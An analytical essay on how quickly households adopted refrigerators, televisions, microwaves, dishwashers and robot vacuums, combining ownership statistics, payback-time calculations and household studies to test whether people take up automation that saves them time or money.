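In 1920 a refrigerator cost $600 and broke down about every tenth week, according to PhillyHistory, a local history blog. To recover that price in five years, a family had to save $2.31 a week on ice, after paying for electricity and repairs. At $150, about the lowest average price for 1940 that Scott's comparison allows, the family had to save only 58 cents a week. Families that kept buying ice through the early 1920s therefore probably had good financial reason to do so. Ownership rose as the price fell and the machines became reliable.

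A family with an icebox also had little to learn. Scott contrasts the refrigerator, which did much the same job as the icebox, with the washer, which often brought back into the home a chore the family had been paying someone else to do. The New Hampshire Agricultural Experiment Station's *Electric Household Refrigeration* (1929), a small farm study, supports this. It looked at six households that had changed from ice to electricity. Four used the electric system just as they had used the ice, and three kept the same box and had it cooled by machine.

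Families' earlier use of iceboxes can explain only part of the refrigerator's success. In 1920, 48% of American families had an icebox, yet 80% had a mechanical refrigerator in 1950. Unless iceboxes spread a great deal in the 1920s, many buyers had never kept food on ice and had to form a new habit. They did so fairly quickly, perhaps because the habit was easy. A refrigerator needs almost no supervision, while a wringer washer needed someone beside it for most of the wash.

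Scott also thinks the refrigerator had a weaker competitor than the washer did. The ice trade was conservative and slow to organise, and refrigerator makers made fun of the iceman, while the laundries spent millions on advertising against the washer. It is hard to know how much a better-run ice trade could have slowed the refrigerator. A laundry could take over the whole chore, which a washer could not, but ice had no such advantage over a machine that held a steady temperature. Still, 10.6% of homes used ice in 1950.

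Electric utilities helped the refrigerator spread, and by the mid-1920s they were selling nearly a third of all new ones. PhillyHistory explains that a refrigerator ran all the time and used far more power than any other appliance, so home refrigeration could more than double a utility's revenue. Families paid for that power, so a refrigerator could save them money only if it cut their spending on ice by more than it added to their electric bill.

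Income mattered much more for refrigerators than for washers. In large Southern cities in 1935–36, 16% of families with incomes of $750–1,000 had an electric refrigerator, compared with 68% of those with $5,000–7,500. This is consistent with most families wanting a refrigerator and buying one when they could afford it.

### The refrigerator in other countries

The refrigerator did not spread quickly everywhere. In 1959, according to trade figures that Scott and Pavlisa collected, 98% of American households had one, compared with only 14.6% in England and Wales. Ownership was 50% in Switzerland, 23% in Denmark, 18% in France and 3% in Japan. Australia had almost exactly the same income per head as Britain, but its ownership rate was 75%, about five times the rate in England and Wales.

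British taxes and credit rules held back the refrigerator as well as the washer. In early 1951 the average refrigerator cost £72.50, or about nine weeks' wages for a male manual worker, while the average electric washer cost five and a half weeks' wages. British families also had less need of a refrigerator, because milk was delivered to the door and a well-off household could telephone the grocer for same-day delivery. Australia's hot summers probably account for some of its lead.

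Once the refrigerator caught on in Britain, it overtook the washer there too. Refrigerator ownership reached 60% in 1969 and 96% in 1981. Scott and Pavlisa point out that a family could use a launderette instead of a washer, but by then had no good substitute for a refrigerator. The refrigerator finished spreading about twenty years later in Britain than in America, so a forecaster using it as a past case would have got a very different base rate from each country.

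### Television

Television spread faster still. According to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, 9% of American households had a television in 1950, 65% in 1955 and 93% in 1965. A logistic curve through the first two figures rises from 10% to 90% in about seven and a half years. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reports that television took five years to rise from 5% to 50%, while the refrigerator took just over ten.

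The Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Families With Sets* lists 20.4 million families with television in 1953, about 44% of some 46 million homes. Its yearly figures suggest that the rise from 5% to 50% took roughly four years. Trade estimates in the Early Television Museum's *Estimated U.S. TV Sets and Stations* make the spread look faster, with television in 9.1% of homes at the end of 1949 and 52.9% at the end of 1952. But those percentages are the number of sets divided by the same 46 million homes, so a family's second set, or a set in a bar, counts as another home.

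National figures for television also include years when many families had no station to watch. The government authorised no new stations between September 1948 and July 1952, because of technical problems in allocating frequencies, and the last cities to get television got it more than ten years after the first. Gentzkow (2006) finds in *Television and Voter Turnout* that once television arrived in a local market, ownership often went from zero to 70% in about five years. These local figures are a better measure of how quickly families decided to buy than the national ones.

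Television saves neither money nor housework, so it never pays for itself, and its spread can't show whether people quickly adopt automation that does. But its success weakens one explanation for the slow adoption of other appliances, that families couldn't afford a large purchase. In 1960 more than 46 million of the country's 53 million occupied homes had a television, but only 39 million had a washing machine. (That is 74% for the washer, which confirms that the trade figure of 93% for 1959 was too high.) Millions of families had evidently found the money for a television but not for a washer, though some of them may have been unable to afford a washer because they had bought the television.

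### Bowden and Offer's explanation

*Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (Bowden and Offer, 1994) argues that this order of purchase was typical. It compares the United States and Britain since the 1920s and finds that appliances for entertainment spread faster than appliances for housework. Radio, for example, was in 40% of American homes by 1930, when the refrigerator was in about 10%.

Part of Bowden and Offer's explanation is that families get more from an hour of entertainment than from an hour of housework saved. Entertainment also benefits everyone in the house, while a washing machine mainly benefits the housewife. In many families the husband earned most of the money, and he might put his own entertainment ahead of his wife's workload. Bowden and Offer add that entertainment machines improved rapidly and that the cost of what they call "electronic arousal" kept falling.

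The number of people who benefit may explain television's lead without the claim about the value of an hour. Suppose each member of a family of four watches television for ten hours a week, and a washer would save one of them two hours a week. The family watches a total of 40 person-hours, so even if an hour of viewing is worth only a tenth as much as an hour saved, the television is worth twice as much to them as the washer.

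Bowden and Offer also find that housework appliances did not shorten the working day at home until television gave people something else to do. Viewing then grew until another hour of it was no more satisfying than another hour of housework. If appliances saved so little time, the payback formula gives a long payback time, and families that were slow to buy them were behaving sensibly. *Appliances and their impact* provides later evidence from Australia, using a 1997 national survey that recorded both what each household owned and how it spent its time. It finds that domestic technology rarely reduced women's unpaid work and sometimes increased it. But busy households may buy more appliances, which would hide some of the time saved.

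### Objections

The refrigerator is a housework appliance, but in the United States it spread at a pace closer to television's than to the washer's. Bowden and Offer's rule that entertainment appliances spread faster than housework appliances can't explain such a wide gap between two housework machines. Their point about who benefits explains it better, because the whole family gets the cold milk and fresh meat.

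The evidence that husbands' control of the money held back housework appliances is weak. Scott and Pavlisa found no significant link between ownership and the wife's earnings relative to her husband's. Their estimate for refrigerators was even slightly negative (−0.046, with a standard error of 0.035), though their test could easily have missed a modest effect.

Tax and credit changes disrupted British sales of both housework machines and televisions. These policies are a rival explanation for the slow spread of housework machines in Britain, but they cannot easily explain why television spread faster. They better explain why Britain was behind the United States than why British families bought one machine before another.

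The economist Ben Fine (2022), in *Consumption for Historians*, objects to Bowden and Offer's whole approach, accusing them of relying on a "timeless calculus" of efficiency and satisfaction. He argues that a machine becomes a normal household appliance only in particular social conditions, and he thinks the idea of arousal just adds another factor with no history. In *Consumption matters*, Fine describes his own research on the order in which households acquire durables. He set out to test the theory that families buy machines when these cost less than the wages a wife can earn in the time saved. He rejected that theory and argues that consumer norms mattered more, meaning that different kinds of household are more or less disposed to own a given machine.

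The differences between countries partly support Fine. Australians and the British had the same incomes and could buy the same refrigerators, but they did not own them at the same rate. But norms are difficult to use in a forecast. Fine measures them by how ownership varies with income, employment and the make-up of the household, and ownership would vary with all of these even if families were simply comparing a machine's price with its benefits. Forecasters also cannot predict how fast the next machine will spread from a norm that becomes visible only after people have bought the machine.

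A further difficulty is that Bowden and Offer's account includes rapid technical progress. If televisions got better and cheaper faster than washers did, they might have spread faster even among families that valued saving an hour of housework as much as an hour of entertainment. Separating the effect of technical progress from that of families' preferences would require comparing machines whose prices fell at similar rates.

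### The microwave oven

The microwave oven is another housework machine that spread quickly, at least by some measures. According to the Census Bureau, 73.8% of American households had one in 1992, slightly more than the 68.8% that had a video cassette recorder, an entertainment machine that families were buying in the same years.

The first microwave ovens were too big for family kitchens. The defence company Raytheon began selling them commercially in 1947. They were nearly six feet tall, weighed about 750 pounds and cost several thousand dollars, and most went to restaurants and other large kitchens. In 1955 the stove maker Tappan began selling a home version for $1,295. In 1967 Amana, a Raytheon subsidiary, launched a model that fitted on a kitchen counter and cost $495.

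Suppose a microwave saved a family one hour a week, and the family valued that hour at $2. Ignoring electricity, the 1955 model would have taken twelve and a half years to pay for itself, and the 1967 model a little under five. A family that turned down the 1955 model and bought the 1967 one would have acted as the assumption about automation predicts.

How fast the microwave spread depends heavily on which of these dates starts the clock:

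| Start | Event | Years until 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Invention (Kohli and colleagues) | 47 |
| 1955 | Launch (Kohli and colleagues) | 37 |
| 1967 | First countertop model | 25 |
| 1970 | Commercialisation (Bayus and colleagues) | 22 |
| 1975 | End of very low sales (Bayus and colleagues) | 17 |

There is no agreed date for the first cheap microwave, so the best starting point is probably 1975, when sales began to rise quickly. In Golder and Tellis's data, sales of post-war products took off at an average ownership of 1.7%. If microwave ownership was also 1.7% in 1975, a logistic curve from there to 73.8% in 1992 takes about 15 years to go from 10% to 90%, close to the refrigerator's 13. But measuring from takeoff makes adoption look faster, because it leaves out any years in which families could have bought a worthwhile microwave and did not.

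The difference between owning a microwave and using one may also have confused research on whether working wives buy more time-saving goods. Kaufman (1990), in *Usage versus ownership*, uses the microwave market to explain why these studies have had such mixed results, and suggests that they use inconsistent concepts and measures that are not sensitive enough.

For the microwave oven, 1967 is the fairest starting year for testing whether households are slow to buy products that pay for themselves, because few kitchens had room for the earlier models and few families could afford them. By then, 22 of the 47 years counted from the oven's invention had passed. A forecaster who starts from the first working prototype would have to include those 22 years.

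## The dishwasher

In 1886 the American inventor Josephine Cochrane patented a machine that cleaned dishes with jets of water. It became the first commercially successful dishwasher, according to the Works in Progress article *Inventing the dishwasher*. Cochrane meant it for housewives, but most buyers were restaurants and hotels. Restaurants at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair used her machines, 19 years before the 1912 launch date that Kohli and colleagues give for the dishwasher. Households took much longer to adopt dishwashers, which in 2020 were still the least common major appliance in American homes.

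### Checking the ownership figures

Gizmodo reports that about 4% of American households had a dishwasher in 1958, 18% in 1971 and just over half in 1997. The 1971 figure is about right. In a sample of 1970 census records from IPUMS USA, a research database, 119,675 of 634,464 households had one, or 19%. The 1958 figure is harder to check, because Gizmodo gives no source and 1970 is the only census year with dishwasher data in IPUMS USA. Works in Progress gives 7% for 1960, which is compatible with 4% two years earlier.

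From 1978 there is an official series, *Households With Selected Appliances and Types of Main Heating Fuel*. It also covers the microwave oven:

| Year | Dishwasher | Microwave oven |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 35% | 8% |
| 1980 | 37% | 14% |
| 1984 | 38% | 34% |
| 1987 | 43% | 61% |
| 1990 | 45% | 79% |
| 1997 | 50% | 83% |
| 2005 | 58% | 88% |

The 1997 figure is rounded, so the true share could have been slightly under half. *Dishwashers, Clothes Washers, and Behavioral Impacts* (Jagger) cites 73% for 2020, from EIA's household energy survey. *Using Field-Metered Data to Characterize Consumer Usage Patterns of Residential Dishwashers* (Sun, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reports 74% for 2019, from a separate government housing survey.

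If the ceiling is 80% of homes, a logistic curve through the 1970 and 2020 figures takes about 62 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. With the same ceiling, the estimate for the washing machine was 34 years. Actual dishwasher ownership rose less smoothly than the curve, by two percentage points a year between 1970 and 1978 and then by only three points in total over the next six years. Those six years included two recessions and a slump in housebuilding, which may explain the slowdown.

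### Wiring, hot water and price

The user of Cochrane's first machine turned it by hand and poured in hot water. Later versions had a motor and took hot water from a pipe, so they worked better, but most homes could not use them. Fewer than 10% of American homes had electricity around 1900. More than half had it by 1925, but piped hot water took longer to spread. In Iowa, 58% of homes lacked complete plumbing in 1940 and 48% in 1950, according to the Iowa Data Center.

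These figures overstate the lack of hot water, because they include homes that had it but had no bath or flush toilet. Iowa also had many farms, so its plumbing was probably worse than the national average. By 1960 the share of Iowa homes without complete plumbing had fallen to 20%, so at least 80% had hot water. Only 7% of American homes had a dishwasher at the time. Lack of plumbing was therefore a serious obstacle until the 1950s but a minor one afterwards.

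Price was an obstacle from the beginning. One of Cochrane's machines cost $350 in 1911 (about $12,000 in today's money). Income still made a large difference in 1970, when a survey of the Los Angeles area, described in Public Utilities Fortnightly, found a dishwasher in 24% of all households and 63% of the wealthiest. But more than a third of the wealthiest households had none, though nearly all of them could presumably have afforded one.

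The microwave's rise also suggests that money was not the main obstacle to owning a dishwasher by the 1980s. Between 1980 and 1990 microwave ownership rose by 65 percentage points and dishwasher ownership by eight. Many families could evidently afford a new kitchen appliance. A microwave needs only a socket and some counter space, while a built-in dishwasher needs a gap between the cupboards, a water supply and a drain.

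### Kitchens built without a space

A home's age still predicts well whether it has a dishwasher. The percentages below are from EIA's 2024 figures, and the last column is the share of dishwashers not used in a typical week.

| Home built | Has a dishwasher | Has a clothes washer | Dishwashers unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1950 | 57% | 79% | 16% |
| 1950–1969 | 62% | 81% | 19% |
| 1970–1989 | 73% | 80% | 22% |
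| 1990–2009 | 87% | 92% | 19% |
| 2010–2024 | 93% | 94% | 17% |

Dishwashers are almost as common as clothes washers in the newest homes, probably because builders now install dishwashers as standard. So many people get a dishwasher without deciding to buy one.

New building accounts for only part of the dishwasher's spread, however. Ownership rose from 45% of homes in 1990 to 75% in 2024. Of the homes built before 1990, 66% now have a dishwasher, so adding machines to older homes accounts for about 21 of the 30 percentage points. The other nine come from the higher rate in newer homes. This split is approximate because some older homes have been demolished since 1990, and those were probably the least likely to have a dishwasher. Families without space in the kitchen seem to have delayed buying a dishwasher, perhaps until they replaced the cupboards, more often than they ruled it out.

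### Tenants

Tenants usually can't alter the landlord's cupboards or plumbing to install a dishwasher. In 2024, 61% of renting households had one, compared with 82% of homeowners, according to EIA's *Appliances in U.S. homes, by owner or renter status, 2024* (2026). Living in an apartment makes little difference in itself. Among homeowners, 78% of those in apartments and 82% of those in houses have a dishwasher, and tenants in apartments are slightly more likely to have one than tenants in houses.

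But renting cannot explain why dishwashers are less common than washing machines. Among tenants, 61% have a dishwasher and 63% have a washing machine, while among homeowners the figures are 82% and 96%. Nearly all of the national gap is therefore among homeowners, who don't need a landlord's permission to install either machine. Tenants also had an alternative to built-in dishwashers by 1970, when the census category included portable ones.

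### Did it pay for itself?

Dishwasher owners still have to scrape, load and unload the dishes. Jagger cites a study that found loading and unloading could be five times faster than washing by hand. Many owners lose some of the time saved by rinsing the dishes first, which manufacturers advise against. In a survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 55% of respondents did so.

Estimates of how much water and energy a dishwasher saves vary widely. A machine that just meets the 2013 federal standard uses 985 gallons of water and 281 kilowatt-hours a year for 197 loads. In 2024 the US Department of Energy assumed that washing the same dishes by hand takes three times as much water and the same amount of energy. A group of California utilities reviewed more studies and concluded that hand washing takes seven and a half times as much water and nearly three times as much energy.

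The table below applies the payback formula to both estimates. The calculations use an installed price of $800, 1 cent a gallon for water and sewerage, 17 cents a kilowatt-hour for electricity, and an extra $30 a year for dishwasher detergent. They also use 30 minutes a load by hand and six with the machine, which saves 79 hours a year. In the last column, rinsing halves the time saved and uses 20 gallons of cold water a load, based on an estimate from the Environmental Protection Agency.

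| Value of an hour | California estimate | Department of Energy estimate | Department of Energy estimate, with rinsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6.4 years | Never | Never |
| $2 | 2.8 years | 5.4 years | 27 years |
| $5 | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 5.4 years |
| $10 | 11 months | 1.0 years | 2.3 years |

Only about 12% of the dishwashers in American homes are 15 or more years old, so an owner facing a 27-year payback time never recovers the price. A modern dishwasher is worth buying in every column for a household that values an hour at $5 or more, but few purchases would be justified by savings on water and energy alone.

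Dishwashers have become much more efficient, so modern figures can't show whether families were wrong to do without one in the 1960s. According to Sun and colleagues, the least efficient models on sale used 2.14 kilowatt-hours a load in 2003 and 1.43 less than ten years later. If hand washing takes as much energy as the later model, as the Department of Energy assumes, the 2003 model used 50% more energy than washing by hand. Earlier buyers were probably paying for convenience, with little or no cash saving to offset the price.

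### Owners who do not use it

In the 2020 round of EIA's survey, 19% of households with a dishwasher, about 17 million, said they used it zero times a week. If 73% of homes had a dishwasher, about 59% of all homes used one.

The results of the next round, in 2024, are almost the same, though still preliminary. EIA's *Residential Energy Consumption Survey (RECS)* page puts the sample at nearly 17,000 households. Ownership had risen to 75%, but 19.2 million households, again 19% of owners, did not use their dishwasher in a typical week. Only 61% of all homes used one, so counting owners as users would overstate use by nearly a quarter.

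Ovens have a similar gap. In EIA's 2024 figures, 18% of households with a range, which combines an oven and a cooktop, did not use the oven in a typical week. Most of them did use the cooktop, though, so the appliance as a whole was not idle. Washers, dryers and microwaves have almost no gap. The 2015 percentages below come from EIA (2017):

| Appliance | Own one, 2015 | Owners not using it, 2015 | Own one, 2024 | Owners not using it, 2024 |
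|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 67% | 20% | 75% | 19% |
| Clothes washer | 82% | 1% | 85% | 1% |
| Clothes dryer | 80% | 2% | 84% | 2% |
| Microwave oven | 96% | 1% | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

The 2024 microwave figures count only homes that use one.

Sun and colleagues checked such answers against electricity meters that recorded every dishwasher cycle in 533 homes between 2012 and 2021. The households were volunteers, and three quarters were in Texas. Those that ran their dishwasher at all averaged 141 cycles in 2019, or 2.7 a week. Among the 158 homes metered in both 2019 and 2020, use rose 24% in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. At 141 cycles a year instead of 197, every payback time in the earlier table would be 40% longer.

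For households that ran at least one load a week, the meters and the survey agreed quite well. In 2020 the meters recorded an average of 197 cycles a year, and survey answers from the same four states implied 191. The meters detected no cycles in 50 of 380 dishwashers (13%) in 2014 and in 15 of 189 (8%) in 2021. These shares are lower than the survey's 19–20%, partly because someone who runs a dishwasher once a month would answer "zero times a week". Homes that averaged less than one load a week, including those with none, ran an average of 15 loads a year.

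### Why people leave a dishwasher idle

An idle dishwasher is an unusually good test of whether people adopt automation that pays for itself. The purchase price, C in the payback formula, has already been paid, and the plumbing and space are already there. If the machine works and saves anything, using it pays off immediately.

Some of these machines may be broken. Tenants may be reluctant to ask a landlord for repairs, and 31% of tenants with a dishwasher do not use it, compared with 15% of homeowners. Jagger expects idle machines to be mostly old ones and counts every dishwasher older than 15 years as unused. But in 2024, 16% of households with a dishwasher in homes built since 2020 did not use it, even though 86% of the dishwashers in those homes were less than five years old, so breakdowns can explain only a small part of that disuse.

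Household size gives little support to the idea that these households have too few dirty dishes to fill a machine. In 2020, households that never ran a load in a typical week had 2.3 members on average, the same as those that ran two or three loads. Households that ran one load averaged 1.9.

Hunker's *Are Homeowners Really Using Their Dishwasher Less?* finds that the share of owners who do not use their machine has not increased, and Sun and colleagues also find it largely constant over time. Hunker therefore rejects the argument, made by critics of federal efficiency rules, that slower, weaker machines have led people to go back to washing dishes by hand. The share of all households that ran a dishwasher at least four times a week rose from 21% in 2015 to 26% in 2020, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. Long cycles do not seem to bother regular users much either, since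 in most years more than half of the metered households chose a cycle of an hour or less for under 1% of their loads.

Mistaken beliefs may matter more. In one study that Jagger cites, only 43% of dishwasher owners thought the machine cleaned better than hand washing, and only 54% thought it used less water and energy. Such doubts could keep owners from using their dishwashers, but the study does not show that the doubters were the ones who left their machines idle.

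The evidence for habit is somewhat better. A California survey found that people who mainly speak Spanish or an Asian language were more likely than others to leave a dishwasher unused. Jagger suggests that many immigrants grew up without one, and some use it as a drying rack. But in the same survey, people with less schooling were also more likely to leave a dishwasher unused. Jagger compares one characteristic at a time, so what looks like habit could partly be the effect of income or renting.

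Dishwasher owners with low incomes are much more likely to leave the machine unused. In EIA's 2024 figures, 43% of owners with incomes below $15,000 do not use their dishwasher, compared with 6% of those with incomes of $200,000 or more. Poorer households may value an hour saved less, so even a small cost for detergent and electricity can outweigh it. Including rinsing and using the Department of Energy's estimate, running the machine costs about $50 a year more than washing by hand and saves 39 hours, so it is worthwhile only for someone who values an hour at more than about $1.30. Few people can value their time so little, which suggests that many households that don't use a working dishwasher would benefit from using it.

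## The robot vacuum cleaner

The Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that drives itself around the floor, went on sale in 2002 (Miller, 2025, *iRobot Files for Bankruptcy; Assets Sold to Shenzhen Picea*). *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) describes it as the first robot to reach the mass market. It avoids most of the obstacles that held back the dishwasher. It needs no plumbing or gap between the cupboards, and a tenant can use one without asking the landlord. Yet after more than twenty years, only about one American in seven has a robot vacuum.

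### Ownership in the United States

*A Home Robot Could Be Amazon's Next Gamble* (Mello, about 2018) cites an estimate by the research firm Parks Associates that 5–6% of households with broadband had a robot vacuum. A YouGov poll of 1,070 American adults in May 2025 found that 15% owned one. The most recent figure, 13% of adults, comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026.

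These figures do not show that ownership fell between 2025 and 2026. YouGov's figure has a margin of error of about two points either way from sampling alone, and Pew asked a different question. Pew first asked people whether they had any vacuum cleaner, and 92% said they did. It then explained that some vacuums use AI to clean on their own, for example by working out a room's layout and recognising objects, named Roomba and Shark robots, and asked, "Do you have a vacuum that uses AI?" Of the vacuum owners, 14% said yes and 2% were not sure.

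Someone with a ten-year-old Roomba that cannot recognise anything might reasonably have said no, while someone with an ordinary upright that adjusts its own suction might have said yes if the maker advertised this as AI. The first mistake lowers the count and the second raises it, and the answers do not show which was more common.

The 2018 estimate covers only homes with broadband. Homes without it tend to be poorer, so the share of all homes with a robot vacuum was probably lower than 5–6%. Pew and YouGov counted adults, so a home with three adults has three times the weight of a home with one. Mello also writes that 11–12% of broadband households owned both a robot vacuum and a smart speaker, which is impossible if only 5–6% owned a robot vacuum. The higher figure is probably the share of homes with a smart speaker that also had a robot vacuum.

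If ownership really rose from 5.5% in 2018 to 13% in 2026, the logistic formula gives very different futures depending on the ceiling:

| Assumed ceiling | Year of reaching half the ceiling | Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of homes | 2023 | 22 years |
| 50% of homes | 2034 | 34 years |
| 100% of homes | 2042 | 37 years |

It is unclear whether robot vacuums have nearly finished spreading or have barely started. YouGov's poll offers a hint that ownership may not rise much further. When YouGov asked people which type of vacuum they would choose if price did not matter, only 18% picked a robot, hardly more than already owned one, while 28% picked an upright. But people could choose only one type, and many homes have several (the ownership shares for the six types in the poll add up to 149%). Some people who would choose an upright as their only vacuum might still want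 a robot as a second one.

Younger adults seem to be the most interested in robots but the least likely to own one. In YouGov's poll, interest was highest among people aged 18–34, at 22%. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, ownership was lowest among people aged 18–29, at 9%, compared with 15% of those aged 30–49. Lack of money or floor space would explain this better than lack of interest.

Adoption can start slowly and then speed up. Microwave ownership, for example, rose steeply in the 1980s, though families had been able to buy a countertop model since 1967. It is less clear when the robot vacuum reached the same stage, because it has changed a great deal since 2002.

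### From bouncing to mapping

Early Roombas could not map a house. They drove until they hit something, turned and set off in another direction. A simple model shows how inefficient this is. Suppose the robot's path is completely random, and let n be the total floor area it has swept, counting repeats, divided by the area of the room. The share of the floor it has missed is then about

e^(−n)

After sweeping an area equal to the whole room, the robot has still missed 37% of it. It has missed 14% after sweeping twice that area and 5% after three times. A robot with a map can drive in parallel strips and cover nearly everything in one pass.

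Many early users did not give the random method time to work. *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) found that people expected the robot to pass over each spot once and to finish sooner than they could themselves. A third of the recorded runs lasted 15 minutes or less, because people tended to switch the robot off early. If a room takes 20 minutes to sweep once, a robot moving at random will have missed almost half of it after 15 minutes.

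Newer robots use lasers or cameras to build a map, so their owners can send them to one room or mark areas to avoid. Some also recognise and steer around cables and shoes, which an early Roomba would have driven into. In Fink and colleagues' study, emptying the dust bin was the one thing about using the robot that people wanted to change. The self-emptying dock is a charging station that reduces this work by sucking the dust out of the robot into a larger container. PredictStreet's *The Fall of a Robotics Pioneer* (2025) lists automatic dirt disposal and advanced navigation among the features that iRobot, the Roomba's maker, added to its range.

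### What people still have to do

*Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues, 2021) studied 24 Danish households with robot vacuums, robot lawnmowers or both. It found that a robot vacuum splits one chore into three: the household prepares the floor, the robot cleans it, and the household maintains the robot.

Preparation mostly means picking things up. One household started going around the house each morning to clear the floor before the robot ran. Another owner never ran the robot while he was out, because he could not be sure he had removed everything. If it sucked up something in a child's room, it stopped and the run was wasted. Like the woman feeding clothes into a wringer washer, he had to be nearby while the machine worked, though unlike her he could do something else in the meantime.

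Some owners changed their homes to suit the robot. They removed door thresholds, clipped cables to the furniture, and in one case bought new legs for a sofa so the robot could fit underneath. One man had his house designed with a robot in mind. These changes only need to be made once, but tenants may not be allowed to make some of them.

Ordinary robot vacuums cannot climb stairs, so a household with several floors has to carry one between them or buy one for each. Every household in Sung and colleagues' study expected to use its Roomba throughout the home, but after six months, one family with three floors ran it only in the busiest areas, such as the living room and kitchen.

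About half of the Danish households said they no longer vacuumed by hand. They also cleaned their floors far more often. One owner who hated vacuuming said he found it satisfying to clean a clogged robot and see it work again. But Schneiders and colleagues recruited partly through Facebook groups for robot owners, and 22 of their 27 participants were men. Such people probably mind the maintenance less than most. In the Swiss homes that Fink and colleagues studied, women did 75% of the vacuuming, counting cleaners and daughters.

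### When does a robot vacuum pay for itself?

Two thirds of the vacuum owners in YouGov's poll vacuum at least once a week, and Fink and colleagues found that a session usually took 20–30 minutes. Suppose a household vacuums for 25 minutes a week, or about 22 hours a year, and buys a robot that takes over all of it. The robot runs three times a week, and each run needs m minutes of clearing, emptying and rescuing. The household then saves

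25 − 3m minutes a week

The table compares a basic robot, which costs $300 plus $30 a year for parts and electricity, with one that has a map and a self-emptying dock and costs $1,000 plus $60 a year. The prices are illustrative.

| Value of an hour | $300 robot, 2 minutes a run | $300 robot, 5 minutes a run | $300 robot, 8 minutes a run | $1,000 robot, 1 minute a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5.7 years | 23 years | Never | 28 years |
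| $10 | 2.2 years | 5.3 years | Never | 7.7 years |
| $20 | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | Never | 3.1 years |

A robot vacuum saves no time once each run takes 8.3 minutes of supervision. If the robot runs every day, that limit falls to 3.6 minutes. In the Danish study, 23 of the 24 households cleaned more often after getting a robot, some of them every day. The extra runs give them a cleaner floor, but each one takes some of their time.

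A robot that takes over only part of the vacuuming is a much worse purchase. If the household in the table still does half of its vacuuming by hand, the $300 robot at two minutes a run takes 11 years instead of 2.2 to pay for itself when an hour is worth $10. The robot might not last that long. In *How Long Do Robot Vacuums Last?*, the manufacturer Narwal claims six to seven years for its own models with proper care, and it has no reason to underestimate because it sells them.

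The robot is therefore a good buy for someone with tidy floors who values an hour at $10 or more, and a poor one for many other people. Homes with small children and toys on the floor have the most to clean, but also need the most preparation before the robot can run. Many families without a robot may have judged correctly that it would not save them much work.

The sum leaves out the value of a cleaner floor, which some owners care about more than the time. It also leaves out how unpleasant or difficult the work is. Two older people in Fink and colleagues' study avoided their ordinary vacuum cleaner because it was too heavy.

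### Free robots

Between March and October 2011, Fink and colleagues gave Roombas to nine households, with 30 members in total, around Lausanne, Switzerland. They visited each home five times, interviewed the family and asked them to keep cleaning diaries. The study is useful here because the robots were free. Households only had to decide whether using them was worth the small running cost and the trouble, as with a dishwasher already in the kitchen.

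All nine households had volunteered, so they were already interested in robots. After six months, three had made the Roomba part of their routine, four used it now and then, and two had stopped using it. None of the four occasional users would have bought one, though all wanted to keep theirs.

The payback formula is a poor guide to who kept going:

| Household | Vacuuming before the robot | After six months |
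|---|---|---|
| Single man in a flat | About once a month | Used it daily |
| Couple with a toddler, in a flat | Every day | Had stopped using it |
| Father with three boys, in a flat | Rarely | Had stopped using it |

The single man had almost no vacuuming time to save. He put his coffee table on the sofa before each run and spent the first week learning where the robot got stuck. He also enjoyed talking about it with his colleagues, who had said little to him before. The couple with the toddler had more time to save than almost anyone else in the study, but the robot could not cross their door sills. When they tried running it at night, the noise woke them up.

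The father stopped using the robot even though he had a background in robotics and more realistic expectations than the others. Across the study, the people who later gave up on the robot had rated it highest before they saw it, averaging 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those who adopted it. Only 15 people gave complete ratings, so this difference may not mean much.

Other households had different reasons for using the robot less. A 71-year-old woman ran it only in the kitchen because she was afraid it would mark her Persian carpets. Fink and colleagues class her as an occasional user but also report that she stopped completely after about three months. Counting her among the households that gave up would raise their number to three. One participant believed that nobody could clean as well as she could, and would not accept help from her husband or a cleaning service either. Several people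 did not want a vacuum cleaner on show in the living room, where it had to charge.

Six of the nine households did not find the robot useful, because they could not see that it saved time or made the home cleaner. Fink and colleagues conclude that beliefs and household rules mattered more than the layout of the home. The cases support this only in part, since door sills, noise and carpets were practical problems. The study is also tiny. If the nine households had been a random sample, three adopters would be compatible with a true adoption rate between 7% and 70%.

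Sung and colleagues ran a similar study with 30 households around Atlanta and let them keep the robots. One man had said beforehand that he would not use a robot if he had to clear the floor for it, and he stopped after a few tries for that reason. Another household liked how well the Roomba cleaned but gave up after five months because it kept breaking down. Others adapted their homes, for example by cutting the tassels off a rug or putting a book under a lamp so that the robot would not get stuck. Three people bought another Roomba as a gift for relatives, so some users thought it was worth the money.

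Both studies used robots that could not map a home, and a current model would avoid some of the problems. Mapping and obstacle avoidance would help with cables and missed patches, and a self-emptying dock would take care of the dust bin. High door sills would still be an obstacle, toys would still need to be picked up, and some people would still not trust a machine to clean.

The newer Danish study cannot show how many people would give up on a modern robot, because 21 of its 24 households already owned one. The other three borrowed one for only ten days, while enthusiasm in the Swiss study faded over about two months. More recent research has also moved on to other questions. *Beyond Vacuuming* (2025), for example, is about what else household robots could do while they sit idle. Giving current robots to a few hundred ordinary households for a year would be a much better test of the assumption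 that people quickly adopt automation that pays for itself.

### Shipments and ownership abroad

The robot vacuum looks far more successful in worldwide sales figures. The research firm IDC reports in *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) that makers shipped 32.7 million cleaning robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before. That total includes robots that mow lawns, wash windows and clean swimming pools, but nearly three quarters, or about 24 million, were vacuums. Shipments of mowers grew by 64% and of window cleaners by 70%, so vacuum shipments probably grew a little more slowly than the total.

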